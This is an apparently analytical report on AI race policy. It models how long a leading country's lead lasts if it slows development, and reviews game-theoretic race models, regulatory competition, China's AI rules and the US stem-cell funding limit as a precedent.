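| Full | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Three quarters | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Half | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| A quarter | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| A tenth | Follower overtakes after about 16 months | None |

In this example, a leader could run at half speed indefinitely without losing its lead. Below about a fifth of full speed, it would eventually lose the lead if both sides carried on. Slightly above that speed, it would keep only a very small lead. At a quarter speed, for example, it would have about seven weeks to react if it later had to stop altogether.

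The measured lag would give little warning of this. At half speed, the leader needs 4.5 months to make 2.2 months' worth of progress, so anyone comparing test scores would report a lag of 4.5 months, a quarter shorter than before, even though catch-up time would have fallen by over 40%. A government that slows down should therefore watch the gap in capability as well as the lag in months.

### How much depends on the inputs

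The 12-month catch-up time behind these results is an assumption. Gan takes it, along with a lag of four to eight months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes such inputs as illustrative. All the results about diffusion follow from these inputs. With a 12-month catch-up time and a four-month lag, diffusion must supply 94% of the follower's progress, and the leader keeps its lead as long as it runs above 6% of full speed. With an eight-month lag, diffusion supplies 58% and the threshold rises to 42%. A larger lead leaves less room to slow down because, with catch-up time fixed, a longer lag implies that the follower relies more on its own research.

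Gan's fuller model adds two features of real AI development: computing power keeps growing, and research speeds up as AI systems begin to help with it. Fitted to the same lag and catch-up time, this version gives a diffusion share of 81% at the start. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are compared at the same date and capability. Gan also assumes that a developer must quadruple its research computing power to double its speed. The leader, which normally puts half its computing power into research, could therefore cut that share to just under 1% and stay ahead. This result depends heavily on the quadrupling assumption. If speed rose in proportion to computing power, and the follower's pace stayed the same, the leader would need to keep between 6% and 7% of its computing power in research.

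As a rough check on the 13%, Gan's assumption implies that a follower would need 1.7% of the leader's computing power to work at that fraction of the leader's speed. Chinese developers have about a sixteenth, or 6%, according to the Institute for Progress, which would let them work at a quarter of the leader's speed if they used their chips equally well. In one of Gan's robustness tests, a follower with a similar speed, 27% of the leader's, and the same six-month lag catches up in 9.1 months. The 12-month figure may therefore somewhat overstate how long the United States has. Tighter chip controls would slow the follower and lengthen that time.

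A more basic uncertainty is what kind of follower China is. ChinaTalk expects that without American help, China would lag by 13 to 14 months, an estimate that comes from comparing computing power. On this view, a Chinese developer with far fewer chips stays about a year behind but moves as fast as the American leader, as long as computing power grows at the same rate in both countries. Gan's follower, by contrast, is slow on its own and would fall further behind every month.

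The two accounts give similar answers for a complete halt. In ChinaTalk's, the follower would need about 13 months to catch up if its borrowed progress stopped helping as it drew level, and only six or seven if it kept the whole benefit. The accounts differ more when the leader slows down for a long time. If the leader moves at half speed, it stays ahead forever in Gan's account, whereas ChinaTalk's baseline implies that the follower gains half a month every month and would overtake after 13 to 26 months. The stable lag of the past three years fits both accounts, since the leader was moving at full speed throughout. The difference hardly matters for a slowdown of several months, but a government planning to hold back for years would need to know which account is right.

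### How a safer leader can mean a more dangerous world

A leader that slows down wants to reduce risk as well as keep its lead, but in Gan's simulations some rules that reduce the leader's own risk increase the total. The simulations cover a "takeoff", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The risk rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety research accumulates. The follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as an unrestrained leader.

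One rule caps monthly risk, so the leader slows down whenever the danger would exceed the cap. If we consider only the leader, this rule lowers its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. Another rule, which makes developers use older AI models in their research, lowers that chance from 75% to 68%. When a follower is also racing, both rules increase the risk of catastrophe.

| Rule in the leading country | Total risk | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total risk if danger continues after the first arrival |
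|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both countries race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pause of 12 months with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Research held to 5% of computing power, safety work raised to 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Older AI models in research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

(Rounding means that the two countries' shares do not always add up to the total.)

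The reason is that the two rules slow the leader at different times. A risk ceiling takes effect near the end, when every additional month is dangerous, and once the follower catches up, the world has two highly dangerous programmes instead of one. Limiting research to 5% of computing power slows the leader to about a third of its normal pace from the first day. This spreads the delay more evenly over the period and gives safety researchers time to learn before the most dangerous models exist.

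A rule that looks best when only the leader's own country is considered can also make it lose its lead. If the leader had no rival, Gan's preferred way of coordinating the leader's companies would devote only 0.06% of computing power to capability research and reduce the risk to 6%. With a rival, the leader would be overtaken after about 14 months.

The most encouraging numbers depend on the main simulations' assumption that all danger ends once either country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. The right-hand column instead assumes that the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too. In that case, a 12-month pause lowers the total risk only from 99% to 94%. The pause lowers the risk much further if the follower also becomes safer. If the follower accumulated safety knowledge as fast as an unrestrained leader, the risk with the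 pause would be 62%. If it kept its own slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. Without the pause, either change would lower the risk only from 99% to 94%, so the large reductions need both a pause and a safer follower.

The percentages rest on illustrative inputs and assume that the follower does the same thing whatever the leader does. A real government might respond to a pause by speeding up or by pausing too. But the warning about late slowdowns depends less on the exact inputs, because it requires only that danger rises steeply with capability and that the follower keeps going.

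### Amodei's limit

Under Amodei's limit on pacing, which Qian quotes, a leader loses one month of its lead for each month of progress it gives up. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and spends a year at half speed. By this reckoning, it gives up six months of progress and loses its whole lead. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower slows down as well, because it has less to copy. The gap at the end of that year would still be three months, and the follower would need another eight months to close it if the leader then stopped.

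The two calculations agree when diffusion is zero and the follower's speed is constant, because catch-up time then equals the lag, as Amodei's rule implies. If there is any diffusion and the follower was only keeping pace, the rule allows the leader too little time. It would allow too much time if the follower had acquired as much computing power as the leader. In Gan's tests, such a follower closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Chinese developers have far less computing power than that today, so the measured lead is a reasonable minimum for how long the United States could stop.

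Amodei also wants democracies to make their lead as large as possible before they use it. Gan's simulations suggest that efforts to do this would extend the lead by months rather than years. Halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time, and reducing the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds a month and a half. A few months might be very valuable, but the simulations leave out what such measures would cost and whether they would work.

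### ChinaTalk's two kinds of slowdown

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American policy. In the first, the government restricts the inputs to companies' research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a chunk of the American lead but not all of it, because each further step in capability needs several times more computing power than the last.

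American developers' 16-fold advantage in computing power is estimated to be worth 13 months. If they gave up half of their computing power, they would still have eight times as much as their Chinese rivals, worth a little under ten months. If distillation continued to recover half of the advantage, the Chinese lag would shrink from 6.5 months to about five, so a 50% cut would shorten the American lead by less than two months. This holds only if there is a single cut, after which American computing power grows at its old rate. A fixed ceiling would shorten the lead far more, since Chinese developers could keep adding chips until they reached it.

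This first scenario combines rules that have opposite effects in Gan's simulations. Limiting the computing power used for research while increasing safety work roughly halves the total risk, but making developers use older AI models in their research raises it. ChinaTalk focuses mainly on who stays ahead, and the leader keeps its lead under either rule. A government that judged a rule only by whether it preserved the lead could therefore choose one that made a catastrophe more likely.

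In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies build at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. Suppose following closely behind is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers, and American companies delay each release by six months. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from six months later, and may fall behind by about the same amount. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap, counting unreleased models, would probably hold and might widen.

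The transition would be the difficult part. American releases would stop at once, but Chinese progress would slow gradually because developers there could keep learning from models already on sale. For some months, a Chinese model might well be the best on the market, even if American laboratories had better ones. The government would find it hard to defend the policy during that time, and customers who switched might not return.

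ChinaTalk says that delaying releases isn't pacing, because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A delay gives testers more time and protects the public from an untested model, but it does nothing about accidents inside the laboratory.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Each of these arguments measures the lead in months, but the technology may soon advance much further in a month than it does today. Under Gan's formula for an unrestrained takeoff, the first six months account for about a tenth of the total progress, and the last six for about 70%. A follower that stayed six months behind would therefore be close to the leader in capability at first and far behind by the end.

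This makes Amodei's budget harder to use. A six-month lead late in the takeoff is an enormous gap in capability, but the follower also speeds up once its own models can do research. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the leader could always stop for almost ten months before the follower caught up, so the time available for a pause does not grow with the capability gap. But misjudging the lead does far more harm later in the takeoff. A two-month error early on would lose a government a little ground, while the same error near the end could decide which country finished first.

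ChinaTalk's first scenario becomes riskier for the leader once AI does a large part of the research. The estimate that each doubling of computing power is worth about three months comes from a period when people did most of the research. When AI does much of it, a company with fewer chips gets weaker models, which do slower research, so a restriction sets the company back further over time. A ban on automated research would set the leader back even more if Chinese developers had no such ban. They are closest to the frontier in writing software, the skill they would need most.

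Delayed releases, on the other hand, would protect the lead even better than before. A developer can use its newest model for research whether or not customers can buy it, while followers have only older ones. But anyone who fears the takeoff itself would not want this result, since the fastest and most dangerous work would continue out of public view.

The public scores show little sign of such a takeoff so far. Epoch AI finds that the record-setting scores between September 2024 and June 2026 lie close to a straight line. Anthropic's scores have risen faster, by about 25 points a year with scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview and 18 without it, though these trends are based on only a few models. An acceleration that began inside a laboratory would appear in public scores only months later.

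The speed of the takeoff also affects when a pause would do the most good. In Gan's 18-month version, the leader should pause at the beginning, and the remaining risk is 29%. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best time to pause is almost 15 months in, and the remaining risk is 49%. A government would have to choose the date without knowing how long the takeoff would last. In both cases, the follower would draw level after about 12 months.

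## Why governments and developers hesitate to hold back alone

The leader in a technology may be months ahead of its rivals and still refuse to slow down. Its government may expect someone else to build the technology anyway, fear that a rival will use the pause to overtake it, or worry that investment will go to countries with looser rules.

### When one developer is enough

Suppose that n developers each decide, independently, whether to go ahead with a dangerous project. If each goes ahead with probability p, at least one does so with probability

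1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. The chance rises because more developers could go ahead, even though each is no more reckless. It also rises as decisions are repeated over time. If two governments each reconsider the question once a year, they make twenty decisions in a decade. With an independent 5% chance of going ahead at each decision, the chance that at least one government does so is again 64%.

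The developer that goes ahead need not be selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth has a higher estimate of the benefits and goes ahead, and everyone is affected. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

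In their model, the project has a true value that nobody knows. Each member estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The average of twenty estimates would almost always be negative, but one member with a positive estimate is enough for the project to go ahead.

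A member who understands this should require more than a positive estimate before acting. In one of the paper's examples, each member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1, while someone deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero. The group could also pool its evidence or vote. Obeying national laws often works within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it creates the same problem among governments, because the country that thinks most highly of the project is the most likely to allow it.

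One historical example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The curse may do less damage in practice than in the model. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) finds it hard to imagine a single city cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world, because governments have built institutions to settle such disputes. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug molecule can usually pursue it safely, because later tests look for side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated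 fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

The formula also assumes that developers decide independently. Suppose instead that twenty developers rely on the same safety evidence. One time in ten, the evidence is so reassuring that each developer has a 50% chance of going ahead, and otherwise nobody does. Each developer still goes ahead 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one does falls from 64% to 10%. When any do, however, about ten go ahead at once. A vote would offer little protection if the evidence was wrong, because the same mistake would have misled most of the voters.

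One developer's restraint can also encourage another to go ahead, perhaps because it leaves more customers for whoever continues. In the extreme case, exactly one of the twenty always goes ahead, and each is equally likely to do so. Each developer's probability of going ahead is still 5%, but the chance that at least one does is 100%.

For frontier AI, it may make more sense to count governments than companies, since the US and Chinese governments together have authority over the leading developers. There are only two, but each may be much more likely than 5% to go ahead. If each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, there is a 75% chance that at least one does. But their decisions are hardly independent, because they watch each other closely.

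### When holding back helps a rival

The usual model of two rivals who cannot trust each other is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. Two countries in a technology race face the same dilemma if each prefers to go ahead whatever the other does, and both would be better off if neither did. A promise to stop is unlikely to hold, because each side gains by breaking it. The countries need something that changes their incentives, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation.

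A race towards a very dangerous technology may have a different structure. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one country (higher numbers are better).

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | More dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only this country goes ahead | 4 | 3 |
| Both go ahead | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival goes ahead | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, winning the race alone is worse than having no race, because the winner may harm itself by causing a disaster. Each country then wants to stop if the other stops, and to continue if the other continues. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, finds this pattern when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits. If the firms cannot reliably observe whether a rival has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other gives up first.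 Reliable monitoring would be much more useful here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country would want to continue even if it knew that its rival had stopped.

A government's decision to hold back therefore depends heavily on how much it expects to gain by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents this gain as a number from 0 (finishing first brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). In its model, a country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If the danger is great enough, a country may even do best to stop alone, since a second dangerous programme only adds to the risk. In Gan's main simulation, for example, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the total risk even though the follower keeps racing.

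Developers can also choose how carefully to proceed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

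The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety level slightly, a team raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en)

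and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra rivals lower s because each team is less likely to win, and therefore less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes the disaster.

The paper also derives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Skill matters much more than cutting corners when μ is 5, but cutting corners can easily decide the race when μ is 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give the following risks of disaster.

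| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams in most situations. They also recommend reducing the enmity between teams, which lowers the risk in every version of the model.

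They also find that teams are safest when they know nothing. A weak team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a strong team takes risks if it knows that another is close behind. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states. Its decisiveness parameter measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. For example, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 99% of the time if it is 50.

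Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win it. It also changes the effect of information. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and give up safety to win. In one of the paper's simulations, states that know each other's capabilities run a lower risk than states that know only their own when decisiveness is below about 6, and a higher risk when it is above that. This version has only two rivals, so the effect of having more remains an open question.

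Emery-Xu and colleagues find that safety falls further when the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. A democracy also chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because they assume that autocracies care less about disasters and so cut more corners. The democracy then responds by cutting some corners too.

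The American missile programme of the late 1950s is one of their illustrations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, which was the opposite of what Khrushchev wanted. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the model only loosely, since much of the danger came from the finished weapons, not from careless development.

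Published test scores give the United States and China a fair idea of each other's AI capabilities. According to these models of the race, that knowledge makes it safer if a lead of a few months decides little, and more dangerous if it decides almost everything. Governments' beliefs about the value of a lead may matter as much as its actual value, because a government that expects the winner to dominate the world will act as though the race were decisive.

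A leader that slows down for too long might not only lose its lead but also face a less cautious rival, if the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right. In that model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But like the other race models, this is a theory of how states might behave, and none of them estimates how much safety any real AI developer gives up because of competition.

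### When governments compete for firms

Governments that are not military rivals can still undercut each other. Suppose two countries each have ten AI laboratories and the same safety rules. One country relaxes its rules, and three laboratories move there to save money. The other country then relaxes its own rules to win them back. Both end up with ten laboratories again, but with weaker rules than before. Economists call this a race to the bottom, and it is a prisoner's dilemma between governments.

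Governments may delay regulation even when no company has moved abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill because they worried that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment.

Many economists nevertheless doubt that races to the bottom are common. Firms choose locations for their staff, customers, investors and suppliers as well as for the local rules, and compliance is often a small part of their costs. A government that weakens its rules also exposes its own voters to the harm. The evidence comes mainly from environmental policy. In a review that Abiri cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Some economists go further and accept the Porter hypothesis that well-designed rules can prompt enough innovation to pay for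 themselves.

Europe is often given as a counterexample, since it has strict digital laws and few large technology companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that these laws impose real costs, especially on small firms. But she attributes Europe's weakness in technology mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, a European government that repealed its digital rules would attract fewer firms than it hoped.

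Clear rules may even attract investment. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms test new products under supervision, and participating firms raised 15% more funding. Abiri also reports that firms that successfully completed the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The second figure is much weaker evidence, because firms good enough to pass might have attracted more money anyway.

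Rules can be expensive. By Abiri's own account, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year, and small banks carried a disproportionate share. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the American think tank ITIF, reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the European Union's Digital Markets Act. ITIF counts those hours as time taken from AI development, though the Act is a competition law and has little to do with AI safety.

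Governments also have a reason to coordinate their rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between arbitrage, where companies exploit the most lenient jurisdiction, and fragmentation, where they must follow many incompatible rules. This trade-off may encourage countries with similar interests to adopt common standards, but the large stakes in AI push them towards isolation.

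The reassuring evidence applies best to rules like those economists have studied, which make production somewhat more expensive. A factory that has to install a filter can still make the same product, but a company barred from training its next model for a year loses the product itself and has far more to gain by moving. The research on environmental rules therefore supports ordinary safety duties, such as testing and incident reports, more strongly than it supports pacing.

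### The argument that regulation hands China the lead

In American politics, these worries usually combine into one argument about China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he called for the United States to outrace China in innovation and not burden its developers with European-style regulation. That January, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, praised Trump for rescinding an order by President Biden. In a post that Abiri quotes, Sacks wrote that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

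The companies have made similar arguments. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both had something to gain, since in the same submissions Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, while OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and objected to a patchwork of state laws. The argument may still be right, but the companies' interest in it is a reason to check it carefully.

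In the strongest version of the argument, supporters can accept that a rule would make American AI safer. They can still object that it removes much less danger than it seems to, because a Chinese developer will soon build something equally dangerous. They can also argue that regulating too late is easier to correct than losing the lead, since a government can tighten its rules later but may never regain the lead. If the leader gains growing advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and military planning, even a small chance of losing that position would be a lot to risk for a modest improvement in safety.

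Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it holds only if the lead lasts, regulation causes enough delay to matter, and reaching the frontier first brings more security than hurried development takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

On the first, he cites Stanford's figures from a website where users compare two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks for a temporary advantage. But these figures end soon after DeepSeek released R1, when the gap looked unusually small, and by later scores China was about half a year behind. Each American advance may give only a brief lead, but the United States has stayed ahead for more than three years by continually making new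 ones. Someone who fears losing the lead can reasonably answer that a pause would interrupt those advances.

Abiri cites American drug approvals to show that regulation need not cause much delay. The median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress let the regulator collect fees from companies and set it fixed deadlines, among other reforms. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but it doesn't show that drugs reach patients sooner than they would with no review. More importantly, this argument can't defend pacing, because a rule meant to slow AI down has failed if it causes no delay.

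His third objection is the most relevant to a government worried about security. If Chinese developers acquire the same capabilities within months, an American company that rushes out a model able to help design a biological weapon brings the danger forward for everyone, including Americans. In the long run, a race may also lead companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. However, a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development, or if defenders use them to repair software before attackers get a similar model. Abiri's objection is therefore strongest where being first brings little advantage and the shared danger is large, which is truer of a model that helps terrorists than of one that finds security flaws.

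### Does China have hidden advantages?

Some Americans accept that Chinese models are behind today but think China has strengths that test scores don't measure. Qian calls these beliefs the "but China" bundle. In her view, they explain why no American lead ever seems large enough to permit a slowdown.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and AI needs a great deal of it. But industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply, and more power can't make up for missing chips. A developer with enough chips for one data centre gains little from having enough electricity for three. Cheap power does let Chinese companies run less efficient chips, which gives them a limited advantage.

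Qian also disputes the expectation that China's huge population and extensive surveillance will provide better training data. Chinese and American laboratories start from largely the same internet text, Qian argues, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Recent progress depends more on specialised data for later training, and China's industry for producing it is much less developed.

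Qian is similarly sceptical about talent. A few famous researchers have returned to China, but most stay in the United States, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. She thinks people mistake resources for capabilities, official ambitions for achievements and a few striking examples for the whole country.

Qian's evidence is strongest for a short slowdown, in which China would have little time to turn these resources into better models. It is less reassuring for a pause of several years, because China might make many more advanced chips by then, which would make its electricity more valuable. The low rate of return also doesn't cover the growing number of researchers who never leave. A cautious American official could accept Qian's account of the present and still doubt that it will hold in 2030.

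That official would have a reason to limit the length of a slowdown, but not to reject every safety rule. Amodei's statements show how the same concern can lead to different policies. He told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. By 2026, he was asking developers to slow down, but only as far as the American lead allowed.

### What China requires of its own developers

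China regulates its AI companies, although arguments about falling behind often assume that they face no similar rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to file their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and keep their services in line with "core socialist values". ITIF writes that Chinese companies operate "under no comparable burden at home", and 17 months after the measures took effect, Sacks suggested that China would obviously not restrain its companies.

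The authorities enforce these rules largely by controlling which services reach the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it, according to research that Abiri cites. Approval soon became faster, and most of the leading models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. These numbers are better evidence that the rules are binding than that they are strict, because they don't show how many applicants failed or how closely officials watch a service after its launch.

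Experts disagree about how much China's rules burden its firms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, calls the rules "quite heavy-handed". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang considers China's approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over Western ones. Both may be right, because the rules are strict about political content and much less strict about the power of the underlying model.

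The Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a more capable model and use it for its own research without going through the assessment. The Measures set no limit on computing power or the speed of research, and they don't require a developer to prove that it can keep control of an advanced system. An assessment before launch also comes too late to prevent an accident inside the laboratory.

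At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping warned that AI brings unprecedented risks and challenges, but he also urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Competition seems to have influenced China's rules as well. Between the draft and final versions of the Measures, regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that companies could hardly have met. Reuters attributed the softer approach to Beijing's wish to support the industry. The government's internal discussions are secret, so outsiders have to infer its motives from such changes.

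How much an American rule would disadvantage American companies therefore depends on what it restricts. Chinese companies already need approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, so a reasonably quick American safety check before release would put American companies at little disadvantage. A limit on training or automated research would disadvantage them more, because the Measures place no such limit on Chinese developers.

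## Whether research moves when one country restricts it

In 2001, the United States limited public funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, while Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries supported it. Critics warned that the work would go abroad, and researchers have since tested this by counting scientific papers.

A stem cell can renew itself and turn into specialised cells, such as nerve or muscle cells. Embryonic stem cells can become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so doctors hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. But scientists had to destroy an embryo to obtain them, which many people considered wrong. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A laboratory can grow such cells into a cell line, a population that keeps dividing and that other laboratories can use.

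### A limit on federal money

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or local money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) points out that the policy opened the first clear route to federal grants for this work, because the Clinton administration had invited applications but never awarded any money. The policy was restrictive mainly in comparison with what scientists had expected and what some other countries allowed.

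A laboratory that received federal money for the approved lines had to keep any work on other lines physically and organisationally separate, which could mean paying for a second laboratory. Few of the approved lines were suitable for treating patients, because most contained traces of the mouse cells on which scientists had grown them. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

The first warning that the United States was falling behind came while the policy was still in force. In the letter *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers from 1998 to 2004 that had used or created human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, foreign teams published significantly more of these papers than American teams did.

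A count like this can't show that the policy was responsible, because a new field normally spreads from the country where it began. There was also little sign that American institutions were staying out of the field. Of the 50 institutions that published their first paper on these cells in 2004, 21 were American.

### The loss in the first years

Furman and colleagues compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a method of switching off individual genes, to work out what would have happened without the policy. Americans had also pioneered RNA interference in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. The researchers counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, separating American from foreign authors.

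Suppose that before the policy, American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. A few years later, Americans publish 150 papers a year on RNA interference and foreigners publish 300. The American share has fallen, but only because the field has spread. If foreigners also publish 300 papers on stem cells, we would expect 150 from Americans. If Americans publish only 60, their output is 40% of the expected level.

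That is the ratio Furman and colleagues found for 2003, the worst year.

| Year | American output as a share of the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 89% |
| 2001 | 49% |
| 2002 | 42% |
| 2003 | 40% |
| 2004 | 67% |
| 2005 | 74% |
| 2006 | 66% |
| 2007 | 79% |

Over the whole period after the policy, American output was 35–40% lower than expected. The loss was concentrated in 2001–2003, and by 2007 the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

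The policy can't have caused most of the decline in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and projects in this field take roughly six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists had already become wary during the disputed presidential election of 2000 and the months when the new administration froze grant applications. If so, uncertainty about a coming rule may reduce research as much as the rule does.

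The estimates for single years are also rough. The ratio was only 64% in 1999, long before the policy, but that may be chance because there were so few papers then. The large, sustained fall from 2001 to 2003 is much less likely to be chance.

### Why a larger study found no loss

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and concluded that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. It compared each group of countries' share of these papers with its share of papers on RNA interference and on other stem cells, such as those from adults or animals.

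| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

(The first and last columns add up to slightly less than 100% because some countries had no clear policy.)

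The American share of embryonic stem cell papers was the same as for RNA interference and five percentage points higher than for other stem cells. Publication dates explain most of the apparent conflict with Furman and colleagues. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If American scientists would normally have written a third of those 42 but wrote none, their share of the total would have fallen by less than one percentage point, so even a severe loss in 2001–2003 would barely show in a total that runs to 2010.

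The choice of comparison explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Furman and colleagues repeated their analysis using other stem cell research as the comparison instead of RNA interference. American output was 36% below the expected level in 2002–2003 and 5% above it in 2004–2007, and only the earlier difference was statistically significant. With the same comparison, both studies suggest a temporary loss and a full recovery. The recovery looks slower when the comparison is RNA interference, since American output was still 29% below the expected level on average in 2004–2007.

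Furman and colleagues prefer RNA interference as the comparison field because a laboratory that gave up human embryonic cells could easily have switched to adult or animal cells. But such switching would have added to the American papers on adult and animal cells, which would have exaggerated the loss measured against that field. The loss was smaller when measured against adult and animal cell research than against RNA interference, so switching is unlikely to explain the difference.

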